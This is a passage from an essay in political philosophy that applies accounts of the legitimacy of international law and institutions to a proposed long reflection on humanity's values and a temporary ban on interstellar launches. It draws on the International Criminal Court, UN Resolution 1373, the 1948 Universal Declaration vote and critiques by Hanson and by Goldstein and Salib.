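Besson, a professor of international law, argues that international law earns its authority mainly by coordinating states that reasonably disagree about what to do together. On this view, consent does not give law its authority, since a state can consent to do wrong, but refusing consent can create an exception. When a democratic state refuses a treaty, the treaty may have authority over other states and still place no moral duty on the state that refused.

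Besson draws on Joseph Raz's view that on some matters it is better to decide for oneself than to be guided to the right answer. A democratic people's power to refuse protects its members' equal voice and helps small states resist domination by large ones. But a state cannot use this power to escape the ban on torture, and its consent must be free, fair and informed.

Only democracies can claim the exception. Besson accepts that all states might count as democracies in the making, but until a state treats its members as political equals, its refusal to consent does not protect their equal voice.

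The non-liberal democracy's refusal would therefore carry more weight under Besson's account than under the complex standard. Besson allows it to release the state from the duty altogether, while Buchanan and Keohane treat it as one consideration among many. Besson's account would make a launch ban very fragile, because the United States could exempt itself by refusing, while a religious state with no rockets would still have a duty to comply. Besson answers a related worry about global public goods by pointing to a prior duty to coordinate on moral issues. That duty might oblige a democracy to accept some restraint on launches, but other states would still have to persuade it to accept this particular ban.

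### Legitimacy without democracy or fair agreement

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law can have some legitimacy even if no democratic body made it and states did not agree to it under free and fair conditions. He relies on Raz's account, in which an institution has authority over someone when obeying it would help her follow the reasons that already apply to her better than using her own judgement would, and when getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself.

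Officials in most countries know little about foreigners' interests and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. An international body does not need to be very good to judge more fairly than they do, so Lefkowitz thinks the bar for its legitimacy may be quite low. He treats meeting the complex standard as evidence that an institution's officials are making an honest effort to find out what justice requires. A state's duty to defer to such a body is owed to the people it would otherwise treat unjustly, not to the body itself.

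Lefkowitz also argues that states may choose whether to adopt common rules if they can treat one another justly by leaving one another alone. At present, the rules they must share are mostly those that protect their independence, such as the ban on aggressive war and the rules on cross-border pollution. A religious state that declined to discuss the good life would wrong nobody abroad. But if it claimed distant galaxies for itself, it would close off something everyone else might want, and leaving other states alone would no longer be enough to treat them justly.

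Christiano accepts that institutions can get authority from their results, but considers this authority weak and uncertain because people disagree about what the results will be. He describes a chemist, George, who takes a job running a Nazi weapons factory because a more committed scientist would produce more weapons. To keep the job, George has to treat his orders as binding. Obeying lets him slow production, so he acts better by obeying, but the Nazis plainly have no right to command him.

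He makes a similar complaint about Buchanan and Keohane. If an institution usually demands good things, people could obey it only when it does, and its listed virtues don't explain why they should also obey its other demands. Buchanan and Keohane's argument from coordination is a good answer for a launch ban, which selective compliance would defeat. It is much weaker for conclusions about how to live, because people in one country can follow them whatever people in other countries do.

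### Who has a say

The accounts differ most in what they imply when one of the test states refuses a rule.

| Account | Non-liberal democracy | Consultative religious state | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous state consent | The institution cannot rule anyone | The institution cannot rule anyone | The institution cannot rule anyone |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Refusal counts against the institution but does not settle the matter | Refusal has no formal weight | Refusal has no formal weight |
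| Christiano | It may refuse, with an adequate explanation where the aim is mandatory | Unclear, because it has no elections | It cannot claim to represent its people |
| Besson | Refusal removes its moral duty, within limits | It has a duty if the rule has authority on other grounds | It has a duty if the rule has authority on other grounds |
| Lefkowitz | It has a duty if obeying would make it treat others more justly | The same | The same |

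Under the complex standard, the religious state has no more say than the dictatorship, although it violates no basic rights. Buchanan and Keohane do not give a good enough reason for this. Their first explanation of why some governments have no legitimacy to pass on mentions states that are undemocratic and systematically violate human rights. The religious state is only undemocratic. When they later discuss global democracy, they write as though a lack of democracy were enough by itself, without arguing for it. The religious state is also not a tyranny in any ordinary sense, so letting its refusal count would not give tyrannies a veto.

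A better reason for excluding it is that outsiders have little evidence of whether its rulers represent the population. Elections let people remove a government that misrepresents them, and outsiders can see whether people have this power, whereas consultation depends on rulers choosing to listen. If the clergy rejected a launch ban, foreigners could not easily tell whether they spoke for the population or only for themselves. Herr, who defends democracy in non-liberal nations, cites research showing that many Muslims want democracy, so it would be a mistake to assume that believers are content to let clerics decide.

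But this is a difference of degree, and Buchanan and Keohane narrow it themselves when they describe how little control voters have over officials. A minister elected for her tax policies may sign a treaty on the reflection that few of her voters have heard of. A religious council that put the question to every community might know better what its people think. Christiano's defence of established societies also extends beyond democracies. He illustrates how majority rule could threaten a society's integrity by imagining China and Vietnam voting as one electorate, and neither country has competitive national elections.

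Organisers could try to bypass the clergy by asking everyone to vote. Buchanan and Keohane reject global democracy, at least for now, because there is no worldwide public used to debating common questions and no agreement that a global government is needed. They want outside groups to draw attention to the interests of people whom democratic governments ignore. These groups would give the religious state's people a hearing but would not give them a way to refuse.

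Buchanan and Keohane could close much of this gap by letting any rights-respecting state's refusal count against an institution, and by giving the refusal more weight when there is better evidence that the state's people agree with it. Dictators would gain nothing from this. But weighing states would become even harder, because someone would have to judge the quality of consultations as well as elections. Still, it seems better to give the religious state's refusal an uncertain weight than none.

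### The International Criminal Court

States have already made rules that apply to the citizens of countries that never agreed to them. The International Criminal Court, for example, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. In 1998, 120 states voted to adopt its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, and seven voted against it, including the United States, China and Israel.

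The International Criminal Court can try a citizen of a non-member state for a crime committed on a member's territory. Its supporters reason that any country may try foreigners for crimes on its soil, and may hand this power to an international court. The consent comes from the state where the crime took place, and the accused person's state takes on no general duty to cooperate. Ukraine accepted the court's jurisdiction before it became a member, and in 2023 the judges issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, although Russia is not a member.

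The Security Council can also refer a situation in a non-member state to the court, as it did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Sudan and Libya had consented only indirectly, by joining the UN and accepting the Council's powers. The members kept a stricter consent rule for the crime of aggression, where a trial would come closest to judging a state's policy. The court cannot try a non-member's citizens for that crime unless the Council refers the case.

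The United States has long objected that a treaty it never joined cannot expose its citizens to prosecution. It repeated the objection in February 2025, when President Trump ordered sanctions after the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year Washington had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors. Yet President Biden had called the warrant for Putin justified, which suggests that Washington's objection depended partly on who was accused. Hungary, a member of the court, gave notice in June 2025 that it would leave. In September three other members, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, announced their withdrawal and called the court a tool of neocolonial repression.

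Whether the court has the consent of democracies depends on how one weighs them. Most have joined, including nearly all of Europe and Latin America, but the three most populous, India, the United States and Indonesia, have not. Buchanan and Keohane list the court among the institutions their standard covers, but their presumption does not clearly settle whether it is legitimate.

A launch ban could use only part of the court's method. A country that accepted the ban could enforce it against anyone who launched from its territory, including a company from the dictatorship. It could not use its territorial powers against a rocket launched from the dictatorship's own territory, and it could not claim authority over the destination, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty there.

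### Resolution 1373

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373 without public debate. It required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, and deny them safe haven. Earlier Council measures had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but these duties were general and had no end date. Several of the duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified before the attacks.

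The legal basis was the UN Charter, in which member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. They had consented to a body that could create duties, and the fifteen governments on the Council created these. Besson maintains that, in practice, states never acquire international legal obligations without their consent. The resolution fits that claim only if joining the UN, perhaps decades earlier, counts as consent to whatever the Council later decides. Buchanan and Keohane call a similar argument clearly inadequate when governments use it to claim that voters have consented to everything officials do.

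States made few objections at first, and by 2003 every UN member had sent the Council a report on its compliance. Switzerland reported too, although it was not yet a member when the resolution passed. Their cooperation was some evidence that they consented after the fact, but the United States was also pressing governments hard to cooperate.

Objections grew in 2004, when the Council prepared another general measure, Resolution 1540, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. India told the Council that it would not accept outside rules on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned whether fifteen states could legislate for the rest, though it voted for the final text. In 2010 Martin Scheinin, the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, urged the Council to replace Resolution 1373 with one that did not rely on the Council's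 emergency powers. UN experts have also complained that Resolution 1373, which was still in force in 2026, made it easier for governments to use counter-terrorism laws against dissidents because it did not define terrorism.

The Council could try to impose a launch ban in the same way, if it decided that a race to other stars threatened peace. Any of the three test states that belonged to the UN would then have a legal duty to comply, whatever it thought of the reflection. But the United States, China and Russia could each veto the ban, and they are among the states whose restraint would matter most.

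## Minimal moral acceptability: basic human rights as a floor

Minimal moral acceptability is the criterion that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It addresses the harm that rules can do to individuals even when governments agree to them. As an example of how global rules can harm people directly, Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Security Council's blacklists of suspected terrorists, whose assets every state must freeze. Even if every democracy consented to these lists, that would not help someone the Council had listed by mistake.

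### How an interest becomes a right

People have an interest in not being beaten and an interest in being admired, but only the first gives them a right. Buchanan and Keohane explain the difference using Joseph Raz's idea that rights are duties and entitlements that protect interests. To show that a right exists, one must name the interest, argue that it matters enough to impose duties on others, explain why they owe those duties to the right-holder, and show that the interest would be much safer if they fulfilled them. The interest in being admired does not matter enough to impose duties on strangers. Human rights are the rights that provide especially important protection for basic interests, given the standard threats of the time.

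The list of basic human rights can change as threats change. People have always had an interest in physical security, but once a society has police and courts, officials can use them to hurt people. Protecting the same interest then also requires fair trials and equal treatment under the law. Advanced AI could likewise require new rights. If a machine could change what people want without their noticing, protecting their interest in running their own lives might require a right that no treaty yet contains.

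According to Buchanan and Keohane, theorists who accept this account disagree about the full list of basic human rights but agree that it includes physical security, subsistence and liberty, with liberty covering at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations. The rights they agree on form the floor for now.

### A limit on the institution

The criterion restrains the institution, and states don't have to meet it to take part. The dictator in the third test state kills and imprisons his opponents, but he could send delegates to the reflection without making it illegitimate. The consent requirement is what denies him a say over whether the reflection is legitimate.

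The organisers would come much closer to a breach if they helped him. A launch ban might need inspectors in every country, and if the organisers gave his police monitoring equipment for inspections, the police might use it to find dissidents. Buchanan and Keohane do not say how far an institution is responsible for what governments do while carrying out its rules. But if the organisers knew the police were doing this and kept supplying the equipment, they could hardly deny persisting in an injustice.

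The word "persist" also allows for mistakes. For years, people on the Security Council's al-Qaeda blacklist could not take their case to an independent reviewer. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Union had violated the rights of one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, by freezing his assets without a proper hearing. The next year, the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. A reflection lasting centuries could correct mistakes at this pace, but a five-year one might end before it had repaired the harm.

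Buchanan and Keohane also distinguish respecting human rights from promoting them. They warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Critics who assume this often go on to wrongly treat the institution's failure to help as an injustice so serious that it loses the right to rule. Even if the institution is the only body able to help, someone still has to show that helping is its duty. Duty dumping also distracts people from working out how to share the burden fairly.

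People would ask why a reflection with plenty of money and the best AI systems was discussing the far future while children went hungry and a dictator's prisoners stayed in their cells. The organisers could fairly answer that having the means to help does not by itself make it their responsibility. They could not fairly say this if they had taken the money or machines from people who were already helping.

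### Enforcing a halt

Refusing to sell a state rocket parts or disabling an uncrewed probe would not normally threaten anyone's security or subsistence. Bombing a launch site with workers inside would attack their physical security. Most accounts of human rights allow some defensive force, but the organisers would have to show that the launch endangered people, not just that it broke a rule.

Economic sanctions can breach the floor without violence. In the 1990s, when Iraq was under UN sanctions, the Oil-for-Food Programme let it sell oil under strict controls to pay for food imports. Buchanan and Keohane say one purpose of the programme was to prevent malnutrition. A general embargo on a state that launched a probe would create the same danger for people who had no part in the decision. An embargo limited to advanced technology would be safer, but only if the state's farms and water supply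 could run without that technology, which they might not be able to do by the time of the reflection.

A rule against building interstellar probes would not force engineers into an occupation, because they could still do other work, but conscripting them as inspectors would. Choosing participants by lot could raise the same problem if governments compelled them to deliberate for years. Many countries make jury service compulsory, but it usually ends within weeks.

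The floor permits a lot that many people would hate. Privacy is not on the agreed list, so the organisers could read every rocket engineer's messages. They could also bar women from speaking, or give the richest countries most of the seats. Buchanan and Keohane admit that a ban on violating basic rights does not address the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions. They require institutions to be open to argument about what is fair, instead of adding a fairness rule to the floor.

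### What delay could withhold

Nobody alive today depends on distant galaxies for food, so a ban on settling them would not threaten anyone's subsistence. But a rule against all irreversible acts would cover much more than space settlement. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and scientists are developing gene drives (engineered genetic changes that spread through a wild population) to suppress the mosquitoes that carry it. Releasing a gene drive might be irreversible, so a broadly worded rule would forbid it.

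The organisers might reply that they had only failed to provide a benefit, and that their critics were unfairly imposing a duty on them. This defence is good when nobody else could provide the benefit either, but it fails when others are ready to provide it and the reflection's own rule stops them. Buchanan and Keohane mention the World Trade Organization's patent policies on essential medicines as another case of global rules harming individuals. The usual complaint about those policies is also that they stop other manufacturers from making the drugs.

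Whether a delay breached the floor would depend on what people were waiting for. A rule that denied starving farmers drought-resistant crops would violate their right to subsistence. A five-year wait for drugs that slow ageing probably would not breach the floor, even though some people would die waiting, because the agreed list does not include a right to the best possible medicine. In *The Egalitarianism of Human Rights* (2010), Buchanan notes that many people doubt whether the "highest attainable standard" of health, which a UN treaty promises to everyone, is a human right. The organisers could avoid most of these cases by halting only acts that would settle the long-term future and by exempting anything people need to survive.

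Delay could also prevent vast numbers of people from ever being born on other worlds, but that loss would not breach the floor. Buchanan (2008), in *Human Rights and the Legitimacy of the International Order*, ascribes human rights to people who exist now or will exist in the foreseeable future, and people who never exist are in neither group.

### The charge of parochialism

According to the parochialism objection, what people call human rights are an arbitrary selection or ranking of values that Westerners or liberals have mistaken for universal ones. Karlsson Schaffer applies a version of it to the floor itself. Even if a few theorists agree on the least controversial rights, he sees no reason for anyone else to accept their agreement. Buchanan and Keohane have already denied that legitimacy depends on what all states accept, so they seem to rely on the authority of "a small clique of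 philosophers". He suggests that human rights courts would be a more plausible authority. He also rejects their hope that standards will rise as people gain clarity, because he thinks people disagree about rights rather than lack knowledge of them, and some deny that it makes sense to talk about human rights at all.

But the case for basic rights depends less on philosophers' theories than this suggests. James Griffin thinks human rights protect a person's ability to choose and pursue a worthwhile life, while James Nickel thinks they protect the conditions for a minimally good one. Buchanan points out that Griffin's theory, on a narrow reading, cannot explain the right against slavery, because slaves keep the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. He concludes that something is wrong with the theory, not that slavery might be acceptable. People are more confident of the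 right than of any explanation for it, although this does not show how many people share that confidence.

Buchanan's own reply to the objection is that philosophical argument can supply only a provisional account of human rights. Public institutions then fill in the details, hear challenges and revise the norms. How well the norms are justified depends partly on how well the institutions do this. For example, the committee that monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights may not have two members from the same country, and states must consider "different forms of civilization" when they elect it. The treaty requires fair trials but not juries, which leaves room for different legal traditions.

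This reply depends on the epistemic virtues, which let outsiders examine and challenge an institution. If a norm survives only because its critics could not speak, or could not find out how it worked in practice, its survival is no evidence that it is more than a local prejudice. So the floor needs support from another part of the complex standard, even though it seems to be a separate criterion. Open institutions can help when people disagree because they are ignorant or have been shut out, but Karlsson Schaffer's objection stands when well-informed people have heard one another and still disagree.

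A further difficulty is that the reflection's participants would be discussing which interests matter, and therefore which rights people have. If they could revise the floor, they could lower it whenever it constrained them, but barring them from discussing it would close a question the reflection was meant to keep open. One solution is to let them debate the rights freely while courts outside the reflection hold its organisers to the existing list.

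Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, finds Buchanan's defence against the objection often convincing but thinks Buchanan's method supports a shorter list of rights than he wants. To count democracy as a human right, Buchanan has to show that people generally need it to live decently. Lister argues that Buchanan slips into the weaker claim that democracy is the most reliable protection. A state that already protected basic interests without democracy could fairly call the demand for democracy parochial. The religious test state could make this complaint about the consent requirement, under which its refusal does not count, but not about the floor, which does not include democracy.

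Buchanan recognises that shortening the list makes it easier to defend. He is reluctant to shorten it because human rights treaties give great weight to equal status, especially for women. This is a good reason for keeping the longer list in a theory of human rights. But a test of legitimacy has to be persuasive to people who reject parts of that list, so there is more reason to start with the shorter one.

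### The vote of 1948

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Honduras and Yemen were absent, according to Malay Mail (2023). If even the basic rights were only a Western preference, some sign of that should appear in this vote.

Six of the states that abstained had communist governments: the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The United Nations' *Hundred and eighty-third plenary meeting* (1948) records the reasons two of them gave. Andrei Vyshinsky, for the Soviet Union, said that the text ignored national sovereignty, omitted the right of nations to self-determination, did not guarantee the rights it listed and left fascists free to spread propaganda. Yugoslavia's delegate said that it treated people as isolated individuals, neglected social rights and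 failed to protect national minorities.

The other two were South Africa and Saudi Arabia. KBIA (2018), an American public radio station, reports that South Africa's apartheid government would not accept a condemnation of racial discrimination, and that Saudi Arabia thought some of the rights conflicted with Islamic law. Malay Mail adds that Saudi Arabia disputed the equality of men and women.

None of these objections was a defense of killing, slavery or starvation. The Assembly also voted on each article separately, at Poland's request, and the results show more precisely where governments disagreed.

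| Subject of the article | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dignity and rights | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| Life, liberty and security | Unanimous | | |
| Slavery | Unanimous | | |
| Freedom of movement | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| Freedom of religion | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| Freedom of expression | 44 | 7 | 2 |
| Adequate standard of living | Unanimous | | |

When states voted on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the rights on Buchanan and Keohane's minimum list passed without a recorded objection, but nine states abstained on the first article, which says that all human beings are born free and equal. Governments agreed more readily on these rights than on the principle that was supposed to justify them.

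Countries outside the West disagreed with one another in the debate. Egypt's delegate had reservations about the right to change religion, partly because he feared that it would encourage foreign missionaries, but he voted for the Declaration. Pakistan's delegate, Mohammed Zafrullah Khan, defended the same right by quoting the Koran, as the United Nations' *Hundred and eighty-second plenary meeting* (1948) records. He argued that Islam also seeks converts and recognises the right of other religions to do so. Syria's delegate wanted the text to deal with the rights of individuals rather than those of the state or society, but Yugoslavia condemned this focus on individuals.

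Still, the vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting commission, told the Assembly that the Declaration was not a treaty and imposed no legal obligation, so supporting it committed governments to little. Saudi Arabia did not abolish slavery until 1962, and the Soviet Union was running a vast network of forced labour camps. "Unanimous" meant only that no country voted against. The article on marriage passed unanimously even though Egypt expressed reservations about it that same evening. The UN also had only 58 members, because much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule.

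Later treaties give some support to Buchanan's claim that institutions can correct a narrow list of rights. In 1966, after many former colonies had joined the UN, the more inclusive General Assembly adopted two binding human rights covenants with a less individualistic list. Both open with the right of peoples to self-determination, which Vyshinsky had found missing, and one protects members of minorities, as Yugoslavia had wanted.

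The vote therefore supports using the basic rights as a floor, at least as a standard that very different governments publicly endorsed. It gives much less support to demanding that a state open itself to outside ideas, because that demand depends on free expression and the freedom to change one's religion, and governments were already divided over both in 1948.

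## Comparative benefit and institutional integrity

An institution, such as a chess club, can respect everyone's basic rights without giving anyone a reason to obey it. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, that reason comes mainly from comparative benefit. To meet this criterion, an institution must provide goods that people could not otherwise obtain, and there must be no feasible and morally acceptable alternative that is significantly better. A reflection on values would have unusual trouble meeting it, because people would be reflecting partly to find out what counts as a benefit.

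### Why the case for authority rests on benefit

For Buchanan and Keohane, the reason to comply with an institution is that it provides goods people can get only by coordinating. The rest of their complex standard removes moral objections to supporting the institution or adds further reasons to support it. If an institution provides no such goods, states have nothing to coordinate for, and it has no claim to their compliance, however scrupulous it is.

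An institution can be legitimate without being the best one imaginable. A rival arrangement counts against it only if the rival would do significantly better, is feasible, could be adopted without too much expense or disruption, and would itself respect basic rights. Buchanan and Keohane ignore small advantages partly because they value stability. But if officials refuse for years to make improvements within their reach, outsiders can fairly conclude that the officials are incompetent or not serious about the goods they promised. Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members included notorious abusers and which Libya chaired in 2003. The General Assembly replaced it with a council in 2006.

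The allowance for switching costs would protect a reflection once it had begun, because a government with a better idea in the third year would have to persuade everyone to stop and start again, and a launch race might begin in the meantime.

Governments disagree about what the World Trade Organization owes poor countries, but nearly all of them want exports, jobs and fewer tariff wars. Economists can at least estimate how countries would fare on these without it. Nobody could make a similar estimate for a deliberation about values without first choosing values to measure it by. Waiting until it was over would not help much. If the reflection won everyone over, including the grandchildren of the clergy who govern the religious test state, they would all call it a success, even if AI systems had manipulated them into agreeing.

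Economists usually avoid choosing between values by counting whatever people prefer as a benefit. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) rely on this measure to argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing the far future. They acknowledge that the measure fits badly with theories on which some things are good whether or not people choose them. The clergy hold a theory of that kind, so they could accept every economic estimate and still deny that the estimates measured what matters.

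### Benefit for whom?

Karlsson Schaffer objects that Buchanan and Keohane never specify who is supposed to benefit. He imagines an institution that prevents irregular migration. The governments of rich destination countries and of the poor countries that people leave might both gain from it, while would-be migrants and many other people in both sets of countries lose out. A different migration regime might reverse the gains and losses.

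Karlsson Schaffer also restates the summary of the argument, naming the subjects it leaves out. In his version, states receive the goods, coordinate, and treat the rules as binding, but the conclusion is that individuals have a reason not to interfere. He asks why a benefit to states should give individuals that reason.

Buchanan and Keohane could answer that benefits to people are what matter, since they want their standard to reflect equal regard for everyone's fundamental interests. This answer handles the dictator's case, because opening his country to outside information would take power from him but help most of the people he rules, and he is only one person.

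It is less helpful for the religious state. The same demand might help a young woman who wants to leave the faith, but it might also distress her parents, who believe that leaving would ruin her for eternity. All three are individuals with interests, and to weigh the daughter's against her parents', the organisers would need a view about whether the parents are right.

Preventing a catastrophe raises this problem much less, because nearly everyone would benefit. The two kinds of benefit can diverge even when everyone agrees about the facts.

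### An invented example

Suppose events can end in catastrophe, the survival of a state's tradition, or humanity's convergence on other values. The full reflection requires the state to meet all four demands, while a halt requires it only to refrain from irreversible acts.

An outside evaluator and a state accept the same probabilities for three outcomes but score the outcomes differently. Both score a catastrophe as 0 and the survival of the state's tradition as 1. The evaluator also scores convergence on other values as 1, while the state scores it as 0.3.

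| Arrangement | Catastrophe | Tradition preserved | Convergence on other values | Worth to the evaluator | Worth to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reflection | 5% | 40% | 55% | 0.95 | 0.565 |
| Halt to irreversible acts alone | 8% | 65% | 27% | 0.92 | 0.731 |
| No arrangement | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The last two columns give the average score of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the state, the full reflection is worth (0.40 × 1) + (0.55 × 0.3), or 0.565.

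The evaluator prefers both the halt and the full reflection to no arrangement. The state also prefers the halt to no arrangement, but it would rather have no arrangement than the full reflection, even though it accepts that the reflection would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%.

The example shows that two parties can agree about every probability and about how bad a catastrophe would be, yet disagree about whether an institution provides a comparative benefit. More evidence about the probabilities would not resolve their disagreement. An arrangement can also be beneficial with one demand but not when its organisers add others. If they insist on all four demands together, they may lose a state that would have accepted the halt alone.

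Whether any real state is in this position depends on the numbers. If the state scored convergence above about 0.57, it would prefer the full reflection to nothing, and above about 0.89 it would also prefer the full reflection to the halt. It would also prefer the full reflection to nothing if the risk of catastrophe without any arrangement rose above about 32% while the tradition remained three times as likely to survive as to give way, though it would still prefer the halt.

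The agreement on the halt is more robust. Even if the state thought convergence on other values was as bad as a catastrophe, it would prefer the halt to nothing by 0.65 to 0.60. But the halt might itself weaken the tradition, for example if people lost interest in it during those years. With the risk of catastrophe still at 8%, the state would do better with no arrangement if the tradition's chance of survival fell below about 55%.

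The evaluator's preference for the full reflection over the halt depends on a difference of three percentage points in risk. If pressing states to take part caused conflicts that raised the reflection's risk from 5% to more than 8%, the evaluator would choose the halt as well. Even with the original numbers, it is debatable whether the reflection is "significantly" better than the halt. The scores differ by only 0.03, but three percentage points of added risk of a global catastrophe is an enormous expected loss. Some people would argue, separately, that stakes this high create authority by themselves.

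The evaluator is not neutral either, because scoring both surviving outcomes as 1 means holding that it does not matter whether the tradition lasts. The clergy would reject that view as firmly as any other doctrine they think false. They might be mistaken, and convergence might bring people closer to the truth, but the organisers could not count that as a benefit in advance without assuming an answer to the question under discussion.

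### Goods that help a society whatever its aims

An idea in MacAskill's Forethought essay proposing viatopia might avoid this disagreement, although he was not writing about legitimacy. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His candidates are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A state could count these as benefits without accepting anyone else's view of what life is for.

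Low catastrophic risk is the most convincing of these, because any government that doesn't want the world to end needs its people to survive, whatever it wants them to do with their lives. Avoiding war is nearly as convincing.

Abundance and technology are more doubtful. The Amish turn down many technologies that would make them richer because they expect those technologies to weaken their communities, and a state could reason the same way. The philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly argued in 1973 that the goods on Rawls's original list are less useful to people whose idea of a good life depends on a particular kind of society. MacAskill's goods also help humanity as a whole, but a government cares who has them, since better rockets may make a country less safe if its rival owns them.

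MacAskill puts reflection on a separate list from the primary goods, among conditions that help a society steer itself. The others include open options and deliberation in which better arguments win. He calls both lists provisional, but the separation makes sense, because a society that believes it has already reached its goal does not need much help with steering. Open options are a partial exception, because even the clergy would want to stop other states from closing off their future.

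The idea of primary goods supports the halt because it serves peace and lowers the risk of catastrophe. The idea gives much less support to the demands that a state take part, open itself to outside ideas or carry out the conclusions.

### Many communities

The religious state would probably find Nozick's scheme, in which people could move between communities with different ideals, easier to accept than a single worldwide reflection. Nozick thought it enormously unlikely that anyone could design an ideal pattern for society, even if one existed, because relationships and the coordination of many people's actions are so complex. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes him on this and concludes that a framework protecting everyone's rights is as close to utopia as we can reasonably expect to get.

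According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, Nozick's framework was to be a minimal state. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who prefers anarchy, doubts that such a state could serve as that framework. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on a libertarian blog, reports his objections that the state would need taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus, and that once it guaranteed the right to leave a community, it would have to make rulings about leaving.

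Nozick's framework would need protection in either case, since a dictator would not willingly let his people leave. In space, a right to leave would mean little to someone born in a settlement light years from the next one. Free movement between communities also does not settle which community gets which galaxy, and one that launched early could take a large share before the others had decided what they wanted. So although the framework is a serious rival to a reflection that imposes its conclusions, it does not remove the need for a halt.

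### Bargaining between value systems

People with opposed values could also bargain without trying to agree on what is valuable. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates this with deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who want animals to suffer less. When two sides disagree about one aim and share another, the side that cares more about the shared aim can make concessions on the disputed one, and both can end up better off than if they had fought.

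Power affects the terms, however. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* works out the Nash bargaining solution for an even balance of power and for an 80–20 balance. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose each side values victory at 1 and defeat at 0. Two equal rivals each expect 0.5 from a struggle, so both would accept a deal worth 0.7 to each. With an 80–20 balance, the stronger side expects 0.8 and would reject the same deal. The dictator could therefore demand more if he had more rockets, while a peaceful state with none could demand very little.

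Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups might also bargain by threatening to bring about what others most dread, which could leave the future worse than nothing. Majorities can block trades too. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA, for example, which a hedonist might consider one of the best goods money can buy. Even so, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely route to a mostly great future.

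Goldstein and Salib argue that two civilisations could gain from trade even if each simply wants as much of the universe as possible, because the amount available to them is not fixed. One could specialise in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers, and together they could reach and use more of the universe before it moved out of reach. Goldstein and Salib are more sceptical of proposals to build AI systems that would carry out a bargain permanently. People can already bind themselves through contracts, elections and legislation, as tightly and for as long as they choose, and it is unclear why they would want a much stronger commitment.

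This is a good point inside a country, where a court can enforce contracts. But rival powers have no court above them that could make either one give back a star system. They would need some way to keep each other from launching while they negotiated, and a halt could provide one.

### Hanson's case against the reflection

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) opposes the proposal. His main argument, quoted in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes so broad that people could reverse them only at enormous cost. He argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come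 to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision, and the regime might last forever.

One commenter in the discussion accepts that the reflection sounds rather dystopian but thinks the alternatives are worse, including AI destroying humanity. Another points out that whether AI does so would probably be settled long before a centuries-long reflection ended, so the reflection's conclusions might come too late to matter. A reflection of only a few years would largely avoid this problem and give people less time to grow attached to a static world.

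Hanson's argument is strongest against a ban on everything irreversible. He allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to give more thought to especially important choices. A temporary ban on launches beyond the solar system would fit that exception. It would leave languages, families, religions and most technologies free to change, even irreversibly. Hanson does not endorse such a ban, but his exception makes it harder to use his objection against one.

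Goldstein and Salib make a related argument about economic growth. An economy growing at 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after two centuries. People could not spend two hundred years preparing for such large changes unless they first stopped the growth. They also ask what the reflection would add if it instead took place within an ordinary liberal society, where people already debate and revise their values all the time.

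They would rather hand out property rights in space and let people trade, even if whoever arrives first becomes the first owner. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. When owners hoard a resource, others have more reason to invent substitutes, and democracies can break up firms that become too powerful.

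The American government could break up Standard Oil because the company was under its jurisdiction. No government has such power over a rival state, still less over a settlement whose probes left too early for anyone to catch. Competition might eventually weaken the first owner, but an owner of several thousand galaxies would not depend on customers the way Rockefeller did. Goldstein and Salib have a good case against pausing ordinary economic life, but a weaker one against delaying the few acts that would put an owner beyond the reach of markets and courts.

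Doing without coordination would not necessarily protect tradition either. Goldstein and Salib expect that closing themselves off would make societies less competitive, and they hope that open exchange will bring moral progress. The clergy might see this as a slower version of the reflection, with nobody in charge they could object to.

### Oil-for-Food and institutional integrity

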